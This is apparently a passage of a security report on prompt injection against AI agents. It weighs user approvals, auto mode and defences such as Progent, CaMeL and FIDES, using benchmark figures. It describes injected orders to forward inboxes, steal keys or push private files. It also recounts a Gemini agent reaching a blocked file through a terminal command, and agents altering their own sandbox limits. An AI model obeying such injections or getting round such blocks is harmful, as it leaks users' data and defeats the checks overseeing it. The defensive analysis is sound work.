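The best data on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, its default setting required the user to approve every file change and command. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. On Anthropic's public API, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

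These figures link access more clearly to users' experience and the difficulty of their work than to the model's capability. The longest uninterrupted runs in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew steadily from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that capability can't be the only cause, and suggests that users were building trust and attempting more ambitious projects. Among its own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better performance may have led staff to give the agent more freedom, but they were also gaining experience over those months.

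Users who give an agent more freedom may still supervise it just as closely. Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests that the experienced users had stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. This works well for coding mistakes that the user can undo, but badly for theft, because interrupting the agent can't bring back a file it has already sent.

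Approvals may not have protected users much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness, and Anthropic also commissioned a study with 1,053 paid testers. The study replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than real users because they weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. Even so, the result suggests that human approval may be an unreliable way to satisfy the Rule of Two.

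Many users had already turned off approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking for approval of terminal commands.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its Claude Code plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Auto mode replaces the user's approvals with automatic checks. This gives the agent more independence, but auto mode also blocked 89% of the dangerous commands used in the study, so it may lower the risk for a user who would have approved everything.

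Anthropic's case for the change included tests by Trajectory Labs, an outside company it hired. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts across 72 injection scenarios, and none succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. Anthropic's use of this result is direct evidence that success in resisting injections leads a developer to give agents more freedom. The result is weaker evidence that the freedom is safe, because with only 72 scenarios tested, attacks could still work in up to about 4% of similar ones. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a software package that has routine-looking installation instructions but steals data when it runs, and he preferred to work on ways of running agents without access to anything harmful.

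A capable agent can also gain access that nobody meant to give it. In November 2025, PromptArmor attacked Antigravity, Google's coding environment, with an injection that instructed the agent to collect passwords and keys from the user's project. Antigravity's file tools blocked access to the protected file containing them. The agent, running on Gemini, then found that a terminal command could read the same file. A weaker agent might have stopped when the file tools failed. Where a restriction has gaps, greater capability can raise L even if the owner hasn't changed any settings.

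The number of injections an agent reads may be rising as well. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users now average 20 hours a week using it. If the proportion of hostile text stays the same, agents that read more will encounter more injections.

None of these studies gave similar users models of different capability and compared how much access the users granted. There is therefore good evidence that people grant more access as they gain experience and trust, but only suggestive evidence that they grant more access to more capable models.

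### How more access can cancel a better model

The email agent example shows how much extra access would undo a tenfold improvement in robustness. The owner starts with Model A and lets the agent email new addresses, then switches to Model B.

| Setup | n | p | L | Expected loss per year | Expected hijacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 2% | $2,000 | $4,000 | 2 a year |
| Model B, same use | 100 | 0.2% | $2,000 | $400 | 1 in 5 years |
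| Model B, connected to company files | 100 | 0.2% | $20,000 | $4,000 | 1 in 5 years |
| Model B, reading ten times as much | 1,000 | 0.2% | $2,000 | $4,000 | 2 a year |
| Model B, with both changes | 1,000 | 0.2% | $20,000 | $40,000 | 2 a year |

A tenfold rise in either the damage per hijack (L) or the amount the agent reads (n) returns the loss to its original level. So does slightly more than tripling both. If both rise tenfold, the owner of the more robust model loses ten times as much as before.

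An owner who connects Model B to the company's files may not notice that the risk has returned. With 100 injections a year, there is an 82% chance of no hijack in the first year and a 45% chance of none in four years. Each year without a hijack looks like a reason to give the agent more access, although hijacks have only become rarer and more damaging.

The wider access may still be worth having. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though people who choose it may already have been more productive. An owner who earns an extra $10,000 a year by connecting the agent to the company's files could reasonably accept an expected loss of $4,000, if the business could survive a single loss of $20,000 or more.

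## Which limits on permissions work, and what do they cost?

An owner who wants an email agent to write only to known contacts can put that rule in the agent's prompt or in the software that sends its mail. An injection may override the rule in the prompt, but even a hijacked agent can't override it in the software.

Prompt rules can still help. In one INFUSE experiment, Nguyen and colleagues put the user's task in brackets, told the agent to follow only the bracketed text, and repeated a reminder after every command. On tasks chosen because attacks on them often worked, the average attack success rate across five models fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. Task completion rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. However, the test used a fixed list of attacks, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attackers often got past similar rules.

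Software limits apply whether or not the model follows its instructions, but someone has to decide what the agent may do, and a wrong decision blocks legitimate work.

### Removing tools before the agent reads anything

AgentDojo includes a simple defence of this kind, called a tool filter. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and lists the tools it will need, and software removes the rest. If the user asks only for a summary of new mail, the software removes the tool for sending email, and an injected order to forward the inbox fails however persuasive it is. An injection can't influence which tools are kept, because the model chooses them before reading any outside text.

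The Microsoft study *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested the filter on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. It counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and 20 against one with the filter. Half of those 20 were in the simulated bank, where an agent needs the payment tool to pay a bill and the filter doesn't restrict who receives the money.

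### Rules for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that limits both which tools an agent has and how it can use each one. In the paper's main example, the user asks an agent to carry out the requests in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week".

1. A language model writes a policy from the user's request. It allows the agent only to search for that email.
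2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The policy model proposes new rules that let the agent read mail, look up the user's Slack name and post a message.
3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice". The policy model narrows the Slack rule so that the agent can post only to that name.
4. The agent reads 20 recent emails, one of which contains an injected order to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt and returns an error. The agent then posts the summary as planned.

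The policy model reads the same emails as the agent, so an injection might persuade it to allow sending email. Progent therefore checks every update with an SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions mechanically. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is safe to apply automatically when

**A(P′) ⊆ A(P)**

A policy update can take effect without approval only if the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked. A person must approve any other update, or a setting the owner has chosen must permit it.

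With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy model, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the ASR was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Utility changed little on either benchmark. However, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion of permissions automatically in these tests, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore prevented nothing, and the low rates depended on the policy model not proposing harmful rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the same concern, that hostile tool results could lead Progent to loosen its own limits. Attacks that Shi and colleagues aimed at the policy model, such as an instruction to allow all tools, raised the ASR only slightly.

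### Following an email through CaMeL

Progent's permissions can grow after the agent has read hostile text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, which instead fixes the plan beforehand. CaMeL builds on Willison's Dual LLM pattern, in which one model chooses the actions without seeing untrusted text, and a second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. CaMeL turns the plan into a program, and the interpreter that runs it records where each value came from.

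Suppose a user asks for today's emails about a project to be summarised and sent to their manager. A planning model that sees only this request writes a program with three steps: fetch the emails, have the quarantined model summarise them, and send the result to the manager. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to send the user's latest message to an outside address. Only the quarantined model reads that email, and all it can return is text, which the interpreter stores as the summary. The injection therefore can't add a step to the program or change the recipient.

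An injected instruction can still change the summary. If the quarantined model obeys an instruction to leave out a missed deadline, CaMeL will send the manager a misleading report. Costa and colleagues describe the same weakness in their own system, where an injection could produce an empty summary. They suggest a stricter rule that everything the agent sends must come from trusted sources, but this would also stop it from sending summaries of ordinary email.

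Suppose instead that the user had asked the agent to send the summary to "the address in Priya's email". The plan is still fixed, but an attacker who can alter that email can supply a different address. CaMeL's interpreter tracks where each value came from. Because the address came from an email and the summary contains private mail, a policy can block the message or make the agent ask the user first. Without such a policy, CaMeL would send the summary to the attacker.

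CaMeL is one of several related designs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, describes six. One is plan-then-execute, in which the agent commits to its actions before reading outside text. Others keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Each design limits the agent's freedom to change course, in exchange for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

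### Labelling trusted and private data

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Combined data keeps the restrictions of all its sources. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

Once an ordinary agent has read an untrusted email, an attacker could be influencing any of its later actions, so a strict policy would block all important ones. FIDES avoids this restriction by storing the email in a variable. The planning model receives only the variable's name and can pass the contents to a tool without reading them. If it needs information from the contents, it can query a quarantined model and require the reply to follow a fixed format.

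For example, a user might ask the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and a policy can allow the planning model to act on the answer, because an attacker can't fit a command into a yes or no. The attacker could still cause a false yes and put a fake meeting in the calendar.

Hiding data in variables works best for tasks that Costa and colleagues call data-independent. If S(d) is the set of action sequences that complete the task when the data is d, a task is data-independent when

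**⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible d**

A task is data-independent if at least one sequence of actions completes it whatever the data contains. Sending a colleague the three latest emails is an example. The right actions for completing the items on a to-do list depend on what the items are, so an agent that never reads the list can't do this task, however capable its model is.

The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

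| Setup | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, policies enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Data hidden in variables, policies enforced | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% |

Hiding the data recovered some of the lost utility in three of the four settings, but enforcement still reduced utility substantially. The full version of FIDES, which adds the quarantined model, completed 8% more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under enforcement. Its protection depends on that enforcement. With the policies switched off, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES, about as many as against the tool filter.

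Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks with the policies on, but they excluded a few that AgentDojo had scored as successes. These included Slack messages that the policy permitted and altered text that didn't change the agent's actions. An owner might still object to some of these. They also decided which data to distrust by marking every field that an AgentDojo attack used, but an owner doesn't know in advance which fields future attacks will use.

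### When the next step depends on outside text

AgentDojo suits systems that plan ahead, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 60 tasks that all require such a change. The tasks take an average of 7.1 steps, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and each requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from outside text. For instance, an online shop may refuse a purchase until the agent enters a one-time password that the shop has just emailed. The user mentioned only shopping, so a tool filter may already have removed the email tool, and a fixed plan won't include checking the inbox.

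| Defence | GPT-4o, tasks completed | GPT-4o, ASR | Claude Sonnet 4.5, tasks completed | Claude Sonnet 4.5, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 71.7% | 0.9% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 28.3% | 0.2% |

CaMeL's perfect security means little here because it completed no tasks with any of the 12 models tested. Li and colleagues had credited it with high utility and an ASR near zero on AgentDojo. Progent can add permissions during a task, but with more tools to consider (an average of 33, compared with 20 in AgentDojo), its mistakes accumulated until it blocked nearly everything useful. DRIFT, which some of the same researchers developed, starts from a plan and checks whether each departure from it is justified. It preserved more utility, but GPT-4o still lost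 close to half of the utility it had without DRIFT.

The test may exaggerate these drawbacks. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask scored poorly. A system designed to consult a person in doubtful cases could therefore only block or allow the action in the test.

Meta-SecAlign, which is trained to resist prompt injection, completed 55.0% of the tasks with an attack success rate of 9.0%. Li and colleagues concluded that training may be the more practical defence. This fits their results, but they used AgentDojo's standard attack, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks nearly always beat the same model. AgentDyn is therefore better evidence of how much permission systems reduce task completion than of how much protection they add.

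### Limiting an agent that types commands

Progent checks calls to named tools with clearly defined inputs, such as "send email" with a recipient and a body. Many coding agents type commands into a terminal, where a single line can read a file, change it and upload it. Nguyen and colleagues adapted Progent and CaMeL to that setting for INFUSE. Their version of Progent breaks each command into parts and checks them against a list derived from the task. Their "CaMeL-style" system keeps only CaMeL's central idea, a policy on data flow that comes from the user's request and doesn't change afterwards.

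| Model | ASR, no defence | ASR, CaMeL-style | ASR, Progent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL-style | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
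| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | – | – | – |

Neither system reduced the attack success rate by more than chance could explain. The only clear change was an increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Progent. Progent also cut the number of completed tasks by about two-thirds or more for three of the four models with utility figures.

The attacks help explain the poor results. One is an instruction to make a software project use an old version of a library with a known security flaw. Another is an instruction to edit a configuration file to give a service account administrator rights. An agent that maintains the project has to edit such files, so a list of permitted commands can't easily block these attacks without also blocking legitimate work.

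These ASRs may also understate the benefit, because INFUSE's language model judge could count an agent as hijacked even if its harmful action was blocked. Nguyen and colleagues caution that their results apply to these terminal versions of Progent and CaMeL, not to every version. Still, the results show that a design that works well with a few well-defined tools may not work as well for an agent with a terminal. Shi and colleagues exclude agents that work by clicking on a screen, because their rules cannot describe what a click will do.

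### Sandboxes and lists of approved commands

Most products use a simpler limit, a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections the agent's whole process can use. According to an SC Media article by a writer at the security company Sophos, none of the mainstream coding harnesses, which include Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern by mid-2026. Most offered some form of sandboxing, but users often had to switch it on.

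A sandbox can stop a hijacked coding agent from reading the owner's photographs or tax records, but it doesn't protect against misuse of the access the agent needs for its work. If the agent has a password for the company's database and an internet connection, it can leak the password from inside the sandbox.

One remedy is to keep the password in a separate program that adds it to the agent's outgoing requests. But if the agent still writes the request, an injection can make it address the request to the attacker's server, and the program will send the password there. A stronger version lets the agent choose only an action and its settings, such as "list the firewall rules", while the program writes the request and decides where it goes. The SC Media writer found no single project that offered all of this.

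A list of approved commands has a similar weakness. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), warned that such lists had made some injection attacks easier, because the owner had already approved the commands the attacker needed (Infosecurity Magazine, *Infosecurity Europe*, 2026). For example, if a coding agent may upload code with the command "git push" without asking, an injection that makes it push private files to the attacker's repository won't trigger a warning. The list would help more if it approved the command only for the company's own repositories.

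Fogel also described cases in which the agent's output changed the limits of its sandbox. To prevent this, an owner has to store the sandbox's settings where the agent can't write, just as Progent keeps its solver outside the language model.

### Who writes the rules, and who approves exceptions?

These systems all need someone to decide what is safe. FIDES needs labels for each source of data, and CaMeL needs policies for each tool. Progent can write its own rules, but for AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues also gave it general rules that always allowed harmless lookup tools. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* points out that people make mistakes when they write such policies by hand. They may let an attack through by making a rule too loose, or break the agent by making it too tight, which may tempt the owner to switch the rule off.

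The usual way to handle cases that the rules don't cover is to ask a person to approve doubtful actions. When a careful reviewer checked Progent's initial policy and every expansion of it, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to 0%. Shi and colleagues assumed that this reviewer would never allow unrestricted money transfers and would reject any malicious address. Anthropic's study with planted dangerous commands suggested that real users are less reliable. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists approval fatigue and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's suggestion, as the characteristic problems of agents that rely on human approval.

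Progent's main advantage here is that it rarely requests approval. Only 6% of its policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions that needed it. Each request also concerns a specific new permission, such as sending email to a particular address, which is probably easier to judge than a long series of commands. However, longer tasks with more tools would produce more expansions to approve.

### Does a stronger model make the limits cheaper?

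A more capable model could make these systems less limiting by writing a plan with branches for more of the situations that might arise, making better use of data it can't see, or writing a more accurate policy. FIDES provides some evidence of this. Its advantage over an ordinary agent under enforcement rose from 8% with GPT-4o to 16% with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, approaching what Costa and colleagues estimate a human planner could achieve.

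AgentDyn's results are less encouraging. Across its 12 models, those that completed more tasks without a defence tended to complete more with Progent, with a correlation of about 0.69. But an extra ten percentage points without a defence came with only about three extra points with Progent, so the strongest models lost the most. For DRIFT, the correlation was close to zero across the 11 models with figures. GPT-5.1 completed 61.7% of the tasks without a defence and 1.7% with DRIFT, while the much weaker Qwen3-235B completed 36.7% with DRIFT. No model, however capable, completed any tasks with CaMeL, which suggests that CaMeL's fixed plan didn't suit these tasks.

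A limit on permissions also helps less when the model is already hard to hijack. The table shows the approximate number of runs, out of 560 with an attack, calculated from AgentDyn's published rates.

| Model | Hijacks without Progent | Hijacks with Progent | Tasks completed without Progent | Tasks completed with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 218 | 10 | 310 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 1 | 399 | 82 |

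For every hijack Progent prevented, GPT-4o completed about 1.3 fewer tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about 80 fewer. The Sonnet figure is imprecise because it is based on a difference of only four hijacks, and a skilled attacker would probably have caused more. When Li and colleagues wrote attacks to suit each scenario, the attack success rate against Sonnet rose from 0.9% to 3.0%.

Limits that barely interfere with the job are worth having with any model. An example is a ban on payments to new accounts for an agent that pays the same suppliers every month. But putting a system like Progent around a robust model, for work as varied as AgentDyn's, means losing far more tasks for each hijack prevented. Losing 80 tasks to prevent one hijack makes sense if the agent could empty a bank account, but probably not if the worst it could do is misfile an email.
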